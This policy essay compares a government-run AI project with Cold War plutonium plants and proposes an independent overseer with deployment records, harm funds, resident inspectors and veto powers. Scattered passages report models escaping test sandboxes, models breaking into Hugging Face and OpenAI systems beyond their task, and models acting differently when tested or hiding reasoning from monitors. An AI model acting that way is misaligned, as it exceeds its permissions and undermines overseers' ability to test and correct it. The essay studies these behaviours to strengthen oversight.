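Deployment records should show which version of a model affected which people, and when. They would serve the same purpose as the milk records that Hanford's researchers lacked. Keeping every conversation for decades would endanger privacy, so the project could instead keep the decisions a model made about people, plus a small sample of other use. An archive outside the project should hold these records and release them only to the overseer, a court or the person concerned.

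The project should also record who accepted each serious risk. A one-page form could give the official's name, the evidence available, the safer options rejected and any staff objections. Officials may respond by writing less down, so work should not start until the overseer has the signed form. A review has to come while the official still has a career to protect if it is to affect behaviour. The overseer could review each decision after two years and again after five, and the government could hold back part of a contractor's fee until the second review.

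A project could also pay for future harm in advance. American accounting rules already do something like this on paper, by charging the cost of cleaning up facilities contaminated since 1997 to the years that benefit from those facilities. An AI project should set aside real money. When RECA's fund ran short around 2000, the Justice Department sent some sick claimants IOUs. Suppose a project spends $20 billion a year and pays 2% of that, or $400 million, into a fund it doesn't control. If the overseer raised the rate to 3% after a serious incident, managers would have $200 million less for computers the following year. Nobody knows the right rate, but even a rough one would give managers a reason to care now about later harm.

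Secrecy should end on a fixed date unless someone outside the project agrees to extend it. Most American secrets become eligible for automatic release after 25 years, but nuclear weapons data is exempt. With a ten-year limit on safety records, the public would have learned of Hanford's 1945 releases in 1955, when the most exposed children were about 9 to 15 and doctors could have started checking their thyroids. The duty to warn people in danger should also cover slow harm, even while the records are still secret, and should rule out agreements like the one the Public Health Service made with mine owners not to warn uranium miners about radiation.

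These measures would help only with some kinds of AI harm.

| Harm | Slow to appear? | Traceable to one project? | Would the records help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair decisions about benefits, jobs or medical care | Often | Yes, if records link the person to the model version | A great deal |
| Hidden flaws in software that a model wrote | Sometimes by years | Yes, if the code is labelled with its source | A great deal |
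| Crimes committed with stolen weights | Sometimes | Partly, through access records | Somewhat |
| Damage to mental health from long use | Yes | Only statistically, as with cancer | Somewhat |
| Lost jobs or less trustworthy public debate | Yes | Rarely, because many models contribute | Little |
| A catastrophe caused by a model that escapes control | Perhaps not | Perhaps | Little, because nobody may be able to pay |

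Harm to mental health is the closest parallel to harm from radiation. Depression, like cancer, is common even without the exposure, so a court could not tell which cases a model had caused. With good records, researchers could compare heavy users with light users and apply the same rule, though people who are already unhappy may use a model more. A trial that gave people access at random would avoid that problem, but the project would have to run it before everyone had the model.

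## Checking which lessons carry over to AI

The rules for compensating radiation victims would suit AI harms that are slow and statistical, but they would be of little use after a catastrophe. Other lessons from the plutonium plants may also carry over only partly, because a pattern that recurred there could have depended on a property of plutonium that AI lacks.

### A test for each lesson

A planner can check a lesson in three steps:

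1. State the mechanism behind the pattern, including who did what and why it led to harm.
2. List the conditions that the mechanism needed.
3. Ask whether a state AI project would meet each condition. If it would miss one, ask whether something else could take that condition's place.

At Hanford, managers dissolved fuel before most of its iodine had decayed. This depended on three conditions: the precaution took time, the managers responsible for output also decided how long to wait, and the harm fell mainly on other people. A state AI project would meet the first condition, since thorough testing takes time, and the second unless a law let someone else decide how long to test. It is less certain to meet the third. Officials would suffer little from a model that made unfair decisions about benefits, but a model that escaped their control might harm them too. If they believed in that danger,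 they would have more reason to be careful than Hanford's managers had.

The lesson about choosing a remote site does not carry over to AI. Distance from Hanford protected people because a radioactive plume thins out as it travels. A model with internet access can reach a hospital's computers as easily from a remote site as from a nearby one.

| Pattern | Mechanism | Conditions it needs | Would a state AI project meet them? | Does the lesson carry over? |
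|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Managers shorten a safety step to deliver sooner | The step takes time, and people responsible for output control it | Yes, if the same officials set the deadline and approve the tests | Yes, though officials could be among the victims |
| Classification | Staff can't guard against a hazard that nobody has explained | Staff need information that the rules keep from them | Yes, especially the results of dangerous-capability tests | Yes |
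| Self-regulation | Doubts about safety go to the people who promised the product | No outsider can overrule the producer | Yes, unless the law covers the government's own models | Yes |
| Cover-up | Officials hide harm to avoid blame or trouble | Officials control the evidence, and victims can't tell what hurt them | Yes for incidents inside the project, less so for outside victims | Partly |
| Dissent | Managers remove the person who reports a danger | That person needs the managers for a job, data or a clearance | Yes, although AI experts can find other work more easily | Mostly |
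| Late reckoning | Harm appears after the people responsible have left | The harm is slow, its cause is uncertain and records are poor | Only for some harms | Partly |

The lessons about urgency, classification, self-regulation and dissent should carry over to AI because they mostly concern how organisations treat bad news rather than plutonium. The lesson about cover-ups is more complicated. If a model breaks into a company's computers, the company may notice from its own logs before the project does, whereas the villagers along the Techa could not see radiation. But an incident inside the project would be easier to hide than one at a plutonium plant because it leaves no contaminated grass for a neighbour to test. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations accused AI companies of not being fully transparent about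 losing control of unreleased models.

The test is easy to misuse because a vague enough mechanism will always pass it. "People in a hurry make mistakes" applies to AI, but also to almost any other work. A useful mechanism should also explain why Naval Reactors did better despite similar secrecy and haste. Its engineers could refuse a design, so a planner should check whether anyone in the AI project could do the same.

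### Predicting what a model will do

Engineers at the plutonium plants could calculate much of what they needed to know. For example, they could use the half-life of iodine-131 to work out how much would remain on any date. Some physical effects surprised them, such as the energy stored in Windscale's graphite, but these effects didn't change once the engineers understood them.

Nobody can calculate a trained model's behaviour in this way. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well on its training tasks, and reading those numbers does not reliably show what it will do in a new situation. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. One of the recent failures happened during the institute's own testing.

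The best engineering lesson from the plants is hard to apply to AI. A narrow tank prevents a chain reaction even when the worker using it is careless, but no training method offers a similar guarantee about a model. The closest equivalent is to limit what the model can reach by giving it no network connection and no passwords. These limits don't depend on the model's good behaviour, but they are weaker than a narrow tank, since several models got out of their test environments in 2026.

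### Copies and recalls

Radioactive contamination weakens as it spreads, so after the Windscale fire officials could draw a line on a map and ban milk from the farms inside it. A stolen AI model couldn't be contained this way, because every copy works as well as the original and a thief could copy a two-terabyte model over a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, raises particular concerns about open-weight models, which anyone can download. It lists stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps that regulation should fill. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, says that nuclear materials have physical barriers and mature security rules, and that cybersecurity lacks the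 same advantages.

As long as the project keeps sole control of the weights, though, it can respond to a fault faster than a plutonium plant could. It can switch a model off for every user at once, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, whereas nobody could remove the strontium from the Techa River. Theft of the weights therefore matters even more than theft did for the bomb, because it would take away the project's best emergency measure.

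Copying a model also spreads its faults. The Windscale fire did not damage the reactors at Savannah River, but if 50 government offices use the same model, they all get the same flaw on the same day. A repair can reach them all just as quickly, if somebody notices the flaw.

### Hazards that change within months

Hanford's first reactor started in 1944 and ran, with one long break, until 1968. A slow regulator could still be useful at a plant that ran for that long. An AI project that took seven years to carry out a safety recommendation, as Savannah River did with one for better training, would finish long after it had retired the model the recommendation was for.

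A model's hazard rating can also become outdated quickly. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives an early example from OpenAI, which rated GPT-4o a low risk for helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About seven months later, the company rated its new o1 model a medium risk.

Routine neglect could develop even in a project that replaces its models every few months, because the equipment around the models lasts longer. Staff might keep using the same access lists, logging software and test environments for years, and a monitor tuned for an old model could miss what a new model does. This would be the AI equivalent of the chart recorder at Idaho that ran out of paper. A manager looking for neglect should start with the parts of the project that haven't changed recently.

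Because AI models are replaced quickly, an investigation report that comes out 90 days after an incident may describe a model nobody uses any more. The report will still be useful if it explains why the tests missed the problem, because the next model will probably go through many of the same tests.

### Talent and hardware in private hands

When the Army started the Manhattan Project, no company made plutonium. The government paid for Hanford and owned it, and Du Pont ran it for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. In the *Financial Times* column *AI is not the new "Manhattan Project"*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) explains that AI, by contrast, came out of private companies that made search engines and advertising software. They first paid for it with their own cash, and now also depend on Wall Street and risky bonds.

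A state AI project would therefore have to start with the companies' staff and data centres, so the companies would have more bargaining power than Du Pont had. They might refuse to take part unless the government covered their legal liability, as General Electric did over nuclear power in the 1950s. They might also keep their investors, in which case commercial pressure would continue even if the foreign rival slowed down.

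Officials overseeing an AI project would probably know less about the technology than the contractors they supervised, as happened in the restart of P-reactor. The gap could be wider for AI, because the department had at least inherited decades of experience with reactors.

Tooze's argument is a good reason not to treat today's AI companies like weapons plants. It is a weaker objection to using the record of plutonium production to plan a state project, where officials would again decide what to build and how fast.

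### Models that behave differently in tests

Plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not an inspector is present, although managers could still mislead the inspector. An AI model, however, may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the British institute's findings, found that this sometimes happens when a model is being monitored. The report also studied monitorability in general, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues found that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they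 had expected in May.

Hanford's radiation detectors did not get worse as the plant made more plutonium, but an AI project's monitoring might get worse as its models improve. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at leaving particular things out of what they do write when told to. These results show what models can do on instruction, but they don't show how often models hide things in ordinary use.

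A safety test becomes less reliable if flawed models can recognise it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous flaw, and a test catches 90% of the flawed models and never fails a sound one. Then 910 models pass, and 10 of them, or 1.1%, are dangerous. Now suppose half of the flawed models recognise the test and behave well. The test catches 90% of the other 50, or 45, so 955 models pass and 55 of them, or 5.8%, are dangerous. A model that passes is now about five times as likely to be dangerous.

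The numbers are invented, but the effect is general. Evaluators can reduce it by disguising tests as ordinary work and by checking samples of real use. They should also treat a passed test as weaker evidence than a passed weld inspection.

### Learning from accidents

The plutonium plants had far fewer criticality accidents after they learned from the early ones, most of which killed nobody. Learning from them required accidents small enough to survive, a record of what happened, and accidents similar enough that a fix for one could prevent the next. People disagree about whether AI would meet these conditions.

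OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* takes the hopeful view. It recommends agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience and tightening the rules as models improve. Its main example is the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities fully. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI has a commercial interest in rules that arrive gradually, but it seems to have learned something from this accident.

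Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued the opposite in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In his view, the first badly aligned model powerful enough to kill everyone will do so, leaving no one to learn from it. Experience with weaker models might not help much, because people can't tell from a model too weak to escape how a stronger one would behave once it could escape.

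A new design also behaved unexpectedly in the nuclear programme. In March 1954 the American hydrogen bomb tested in Castle Bravo exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. They had learned from dozens of earlier tests without discovering that reaction. Fallout made Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill.

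A state AI project can probably learn from failures that repeat, such as poor containment or late reporting. It has much less reason to expect a warning before a large jump in ability, so it should take most of its precautions before the jump, though even those may not be enough if Yudkowsky is right.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Much of the debate over nuclear analogies is about whether the government should build AI the way it built the bomb. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons notes. The following month Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposes such a project. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, quotes their objection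 that it "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate AI, and call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

The Cold War supports only half of this. The Soviet Union refused to accept an American monopoly, but it responded by building its own bomb, and neither side attacked the other's plutonium plants. Sabotage may be more tempting with AI, because a rival could attempt it over a network instead of bombing a site. If so, a state AI project would face a danger that Hanford largely did not. Investigators would find it harder to tell an accident from an attack, and security officials would have a stronger argument for keeping both secret.

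Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, want a large national programme modelled on Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. Each cost about 0.4% of America's national income a year, or about $100 billion today, but Apollo was public and civilian, and they argue that a secret military project would make people distrust AI. Apollo's record supports their case for openness, since NASA quickly published its findings on the 1967 fire. But Apollo also had a deadline and a rival, and its openness didn't prevent the fire. Openness would probably help a state AI project correct its mistakes without making it less hurried.

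Gibbons is more concerned with who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the heads of AI companies have similar power over releasing models that could eventually harm millions. Gibbons accepts the analogy as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility, but nuclear weapons, unlike AI models, are not released for the public to use. Putting a minister in charge of releases would not solve the problem Gibbons describes, because one person could still make the decision.

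Tooze also distrusts the people now in charge, business leaders with large conflicts of interest. Another objection is that the first atomic bombs could destroy a city but not a civilisation, a danger that came only with hydrogen bombs in the 1950s. The early plutonium plants therefore tell us little about how bad an AI disaster could be, although they remain a fair guide to how officials behave under pressure.

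In the R Street Institute essay, Thierer sees government control itself as the main danger. Thierer opposes both outright ownership and softer versions, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the public to own half of the large AI companies. Thierer expects innovation to suffer because officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support. The Atomic Energy Commission's history gives a safety reason to worry about public stakes too, since a government that profits from a model would have a motive to approve it. But private competition isn't automatically safer. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely.

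Other people want to borrow nuclear safety rules without copying the project that made them necessary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation, finance and other fields. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal that circulated in November, would have the government set hazard levels for AI within six months, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs.

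Matching safeguards to danger is sensible, but hazard levels are much harder to assign to AI models than to nuclear facilities. The Department of Energy sorts its facilities mainly by how much radioactive material they hold and how far an accident could spread it, both of which engineers can estimate. A test of an AI model shows only the least it can do, and the same model may do more next month if someone gives it better tools or instructions. An AI hazard level should therefore expire after a few months, or whenever the model gets new tools. When evaluators disagree, the higher level should apply until they settle the matter.

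Most of these critics have good arguments against imitating the Manhattan Project, but none shows that a government that did imitate it could safely ignore what happened at Hanford.

### How far the Soviet lessons fit China

A Chinese state AI project would share some of the conditions behind the Soviet record. China censors its press, and the Communist Party controls the courts, so officials could hide an accident and victims would struggle to sue. More recent Chinese cases are probably a better guide than Mayak, and they show that China can reform after a cover-up but still fail to protect people who give warnings. In 2003 a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that officials were hiding SARS cases in Beijing, and the health minister lost his post within weeks. The government then built a national system for hospitals to report outbreaks directly. In January 2020, police in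 Wuhan still reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19.

Other conditions differ. Mayak's worst years came soon after a ruinous war, and its managers had little experience with plutonium. These conditions probably explain a good part of its high worker doses. China today is much richer than the Soviet Union was then, and its AI engineers are among the world's most experienced. Chessen and Martell point out that China is also very good at building power stations and data centres. A Chinese project would have less excuse for poor equipment, but its leaders might still not spend the money on safety.

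Chinese developers are also more open than the Soviet atomic ministry was. Many publish their models' weights, so foreigners can test the models. Weak safety isn't particular to China either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: DeepSeek from China, xAI from the United States and Mistral from France. But these grades are for companies, and a government project might publish neither its weights nor its safety policies.

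International scientific meetings offer some hope because they can spread safety methods, but they reveal little about what happens inside a secret plant. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists several senior Chinese researchers on the steering committee of an international exchange on AI safety held in May 2026. The Soviet bomb physicist Igor Kurchatov also took part in such contacts, lecturing at Britain's Harwell research centre in April 1956, but the Soviet government still hid the explosion at Mayak the following year.

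American planners should therefore expect a Chinese state project to hide its accidents, but they have much less reason to assume it would be as reckless as Mayak was in 1951. Anyone who wanted to cut American precautions would find that assumption convenient, so someone outside the project should check it against current intelligence.

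## Designing an independent overseer for a government-run AI project

In a government-run AI project, someone outside the project would have to check its estimates of the rival, approve exemptions from waiting periods, receive staff reports and investigate accidents. If one overseer did all of this, the project's safety would depend heavily on how Congress set it up. The closest American model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has checked the nuclear weapons plants from outside since the end of the Cold War. By late 2026, most of the board's seats were empty and the Department of Energy was refusing to give it safety documents.

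### How the Safety Board works

President Reagan signed the law creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board on September 29, 1988, the day before two congressional committees released Du Pont's list of reactor incidents at Savannah River. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* explains that the waning Cold War and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had turned attention to safety. Lawmakers doubted that the Department of Energy could keep its plants safe without outside checks.

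The Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. About 110 staff, nearly two thirds of them in technical jobs, cover roughly 100 facilities at 10 sites. They review designs and safety standards, and investigate events that could harm workers or the public.

The Board's main power is to send the energy secretary a formal recommendation. The Board must publish it, and the secretary must answer in writing. The secretary can reject it, but must do so publicly. The Board can't write rules, fine anyone or close a plant.

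It is hard to tell how much safer the Board has made the plants, because it was created ten years after the last American criticality accident and shortly before most of the plants stopped full production. In 1994 the Board recommended faster work to stabilise the plutonium that the shutdown had left in tanks and containers. The department agreed, but the work took more than a decade. The Board also did not prevent an accident in 2014, when a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository and exposed about 20 workers to small doses of radiation.

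The Board's engineers find faults the department has missed, which is the best evidence in the Board's favour. In the 2024 fiscal year it sent 20 letters with technical reports on safety problems. One concerned a new plutonium plant at Savannah River, whose designers had assumed that workers would see or smell a spill or fire and get out before receiving any radiation dose. The department's other plutonium plants do not rely on this assumption. Correcting a design costs far less than rebuilding a finished plant.

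The department can reject the Board's advice, though, as it did in 2019 when the Board recommended better protection for workers at Savannah River's tritium plant. The Board then asked for annual progress reports, and the one due in April 2026 had not arrived by July.

### Mandate

The law limits the Board to "defense nuclear facilities" and excludes the safety of the weapons themselves. Both limits are reasonable, but they give the department grounds to dispute the Board's jurisdiction when it would rather not answer a question. In March 2026 the department stopped helping with a review of electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction over the review. The testers are meant partly to keep stray electricity out of nuclear explosives, the danger Peurifoy warned about for years.

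A narrow mandate would be even easier to escape in a state AI project. Officials could say that a model still in training isn't yet a product, or that a contractor's data centre isn't part of the project. The mandate should cover every model the project trains, tests or uses, wherever it runs and whoever employs the staff. It should also cover draft safety rules, since advice is most useful before officials decide. In a disagreement about scope, the overseer's view should apply until a court decides otherwise.

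### Appointment and removal

The president appoints the members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and the Senate confirms them. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three can belong to one party. These rules did not keep the Board working well. In 2017 its chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed abolishing it. Two outside assessments in 2018 found that divisions among the members were the main cause of its poor morale and performance. GAO reports that the Board has since carried out 36 of 41 recommendations for improving its management.

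Spreading the appointments among Congress, the courts and scientific bodies would make it harder for one president to control an overseer, but the American Constitution restricts this. Congress can choose the members of a body that only advises, but the president or a department head must generally appoint people who can block the government's decisions. An overseer with that power will therefore probably depend on presidents for its members. Congress could at least require the president to choose from a list drawn up by the National Academies or explain in public why nobody on it was suitable.

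A law against dismissing members without good cause is worth having, but a president might ignore it, as Trump did when he removed Christopher Hanson from the NRC. The overseer should be able to keep working after a dismissal, which depends mainly on how empty seats are handled.

### Clearances and access

The law entitles the Board to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. The secretary may deny access to an individual who lacks a clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties. The department has twice tried to narrow the Board's right of access.

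The first attempt was a May 2018 order that, according to Defense Daily, sharply limited the Board's access to contractors. At a hearing that August, Board staff testified that they had since struggled to get information, including some about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that department officials denied changing their approach to safety. Congress sided with the Board in the defence law for 2020, which restricted the secretary's power to refuse access and confirmed that the Board could see internal deliberations if it kept them confidential. The two agencies signed an agreement on access in 2022.

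On March 10, 2026, two senior officials sent the department's field managers a memorandum that revived much of the 2018 position. They told the managers not to share draft standards and to refer doubtful requests to headquarters. Some of their points are fair. The Board can't direct operations, not every building on a weapons site is a defence nuclear facility, and officials may discuss drafts less frankly if outsiders will read them. But Congress had already settled the question of drafts. The officials cited the exclusion for weapons safety but left out the next sentence of the law, which gives the Board any weapons information it needs for its work. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) set out these objections in a letter to the secretary on April 29 and had received no reply by July.

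The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's reports to Congress show how quickly its access shrank. In July 2025 the Board (2025) reported no denials for the previous six months. In January 2026 the Board (2026) still reported no formal denials but complained of late answers. By July the Board (2026) listed eight explicit denials and called its access problems the most significant in its history. When it asked for the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic safety rules at Pantex, for example, the department replied that the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

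An AI overseer would need the same broad right of access and a way to enforce it. The simplest way is to make the project's next step depend on that access, so that managers who withhold test results can't start the next training run. An agency outside the project should handle the inspectors' clearances, or the project could keep out a critical inspector by delaying the paperwork.

### Resident inspectors

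The Board keeps resident inspectors or other technical staff at five of its 10 sites. They watch the work day to day and send weekly reports, which the Board publishes. Engineers write monthly reports on the other five.

Five of the eight denials in 2026 concerned the Nevada National Security Site, which has no resident inspector. A resident inspector can at least notice that a meeting is taking place, but staff in Washington relied on reports, schedules and databases from the site, so the department could cut them off without turning anyone away. The site's managers stopped sending some reports in January and withdrew access to databases in February, both without telling the Board. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) showed that the dispute was still unresolved in late November.

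In a state AI project, resident inspectors should sit with the teams that train and test the models. They should be able to read the logs and run their own tests without asking permission each time. In his November plan, Amodei makes a similar proposal for evaluators inside private companies. Inspectors who stay at one site for years may start to see their hosts' problems as their own, so they should move to another every two or three years.

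### Advice or a veto

Advice has two advantages over a veto. An adviser can raise a small doubt without stopping the work, and the people running the project remain clearly responsible for the result. But the Board's experience shows that advice can be weak when the recipient has other priorities. A bad decision about an AI model could also be harder to reverse than a bad design for a plutonium plant.

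The overseer could advise on most matters and have a veto over a few dangerous steps. These might be starting a much larger training run, giving a model new powers such as unsupervised internet access, and releasing it outside the project. The project would have to show why each step was safe before taking it, so the overseer would not have to prove that it was dangerous.

The president should be able to overrule the veto, because a real emergency might leave no time to settle a disagreement. But the president should have to do so personally and in writing, and send the reasons to Congress within 48 hours. This would work somewhat like the Board's published recommendations, except that the veto would stand if the president did nothing. At the plutonium plants, work usually continued when an official did nothing about a warning.

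### Publication and budget

An adviser gets most of its influence from publishing its findings, and publishing is useful even to an overseer with a veto. The Board can release its weekly reports because most of what they contain isn't secret. The overseer of an AI project would handle more secret material, so each of its reports should have a public account of what it examined, what it found and what it asked the project to do, and a classified annex for cleared members of Congress. The public part should state how many findings appear only in the annex, because a sharp rise in that number may mean officials are classifying too much.

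Oversight is cheap compared with the work it covers. Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* reports that the House voted to authorise $32.76 billion in 2027 for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons plants. Even at $500,000 each a year, the Board's 110 staff would cost $55 million, less than 0.2% of that sum.

Even a small oversight budget is vulnerable if the producer, or a department that wants the product, controls it. Congress should fund the AI overseer directly and in proportion to the project's spending, so that oversight grows with the work. The money should also last through a government shutdown. In April 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) advised the Department of Energy to keep enough federal safety staff on duty in any future lapse in funding, because contractors may keep working when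 many officials can't.

### How the Board lost its quorum

Joyce Connery, the Board's chair, retired in January 2025, leaving two members, one short of a quorum. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, finished his second term on October 18. According to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025), that left only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027. The Board would then have no members unless someone else joined first.

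More than one president is responsible for the Board's vacancies. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) notes that the Board had not been full since before the Covid pandemic. In November 2025 the Senate still had no nominations to consider. The campaign site nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) blames administrations of both parties. In 2026 the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* was still criticising the White House for nominating too few people.

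Without a quorum, the Board can't issue formal recommendations, which are the only recommendations the secretary must answer in public. The practical loss was smaller than it sounds, because the Board had not issued one since January 2024. Inspectors kept working. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the department.

But the vacancies also seem to have weakened the powers that remained. Starting in October 2025, the month Summers left, Board staff noticed that a growing number of requests were going unanswered. Some department officials said they had not responded to certain requests because the Board lacked a quorum, although the duty to cooperate doesn't depend on one. The department was also pushing for more production and rewriting its safety rules, so the empty seats were probably not the only reason.

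### How often a quorum would exist

Suppose each of the five seats is filled 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of having at least three members is the sum of three cases:

- Exactly three: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 35%
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 26%
- All five: 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

The board would be able to act about 68% of the time. If each seat were filled 80% of the time, that would rise to 94%.

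It is unrealistic to assume that seats fall vacant independently, because one president nominates for every seat and one Senate confirms them. A president who neglects one vacancy will usually neglect the others. Suppose instead that half of presidents keep each seat filled 90% of the time and the other half only 30%. Each seat is still filled 60% of the time on average, but a quorum exists only 58% of the time. Under the neglectful presidents, whose projects may most need oversight, a quorum exists only 16% of the time.

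| How often each seat is filled | Quorum of three | Quorum of two |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, independently | 68% | 91% |
| 80%, independently | 94% | 99% |
| 90% under half of presidents, 30% under the rest | 58% | 74% |

A holdover rule, which lets members stay until a successor arrives, would greatly reduce vacancies. If terms last five years and each seat is empty for two of them, it is filled 60% of the time. Letting members stay for up to one extra year halves the gap and raises the figure to 80%. The defence law for 2020, however, stopped Board members from serving past their terms in most cases. That prevents a president from keeping a favourite indefinitely without a new Senate vote, but a one-year limit on holdovers would also prevent it.

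A holdover rule would not have preserved the quorum in 2025, because Connery retired, and keeping Summers would have left only two members. The AI overseer should therefore also have two alternates, whom the Senate confirms in advance and who step in automatically. A quorum of two would also help, though two people can easily deadlock or miss the same problem.

If even that fails, the overseer's chief inspector should take over all its powers, including the veto. A stricter rule would freeze the project until the seats were filled. That would give the president a strong reason to nominate people, but also let a few senators stop the project by delaying a vote.

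### The government's AI testing centre

The American body whose work is closest to an AI overseer's is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News and PBS News, describes the center as tiny and reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The story also revealed that the center's staff reported informally to the White House.

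Control of the centre had been moving to the White House for some time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, said that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier. They were Michael Kratsios, who leads science policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

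This might give the testers more influence, since their warnings would reach the president more directly. It would also make it easier for the White House to soften a warning before anyone else heard it. That risk would be greater in a state AI project than it is while private companies build the models.

| | Safety Board | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Independent agency | Division of the Commerce Department |
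| Leadership in late 2026 | One member out of five | No permanent leader |
| Publication | Recommendations and inspectors' reports | Research stopped |
| Who it answers to | Reports to Congress as well as the energy secretary | The commerce secretary, and informally the White House |

Even when weakened, the Board could tell Congress which documents the department had refused to give it, because the law requires a report on denials every six months. CAISSI's difficulties, by contrast, became public through anonymous sources.

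### Three proposals for checking AI

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a case in which the American government takes direct control of the most advanced AI work. Its main proposal is that Congress empower a board of technical experts to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model or widening its permissions. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and internal auditors would examine how managers handle that risk.

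The plan is especially good on how the board would learn of a problem. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for stopping work, to give the board time to think. Urgent warnings would go through a system modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

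However, Hastings-Woodhouse counts the board as part of the project's leadership. Members who share responsibility for the project's success could face the same pressure as the Atomic Energy Commission's members did in 1956. It would be safer to place the board outside the project and keep its powers the same.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to use federally funded research centres is narrower, since it concerns the government's secret tests of hacking ability. It compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal scheme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before officials decide whether to authorise them. The research centres already have secure buildings and engineers with security clearances, so a new overseer could hire the centres at its own expense in its first years while it recruits its own staff.

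Amodei's plan, which covers private companies, has the strongest powers of the three, with embedded evaluators, automatic waits and government authority to block training.

| Proposal | Who checks | Who can block | What a state project would need to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Expert board, risk team and auditors | The board | Move the board outside the project |
| Federation of American Scientists | Research centres | Cleared agencies | Have the overseer hire the centres |
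| Amodei | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | The government | Give the blocking power to a body that isn't building the model |

### A sample charter

1. **Mandate.** The overseer checks the safety and security of every model the project trains, tests or uses, and reviews draft safety rules. Its view of its own mandate applies until a court rules otherwise.
2. **Members.** There are five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three from one party. The president chooses them from a National Academies list or publishes reasons for going outside it.
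3. **Removal.** The president may remove a member only for misconduct or neglect of duty, and must give Congress the reasons 30 days in advance. An alternate takes the seat on the day it becomes empty.
4. **Access.** Inspectors may see any place, person, model, log or document. If the project refuses or doesn't answer within five working days, it can't take its next major step until it complies.
5. **Resident inspectors.** At least two work at every site and move to another after three years.
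6. **Approval.** The project needs consent before it doubles the computing power behind its best model, gives a model significant new access or releases one. The overseer decides within 14 days and may extend this once, by another 14.
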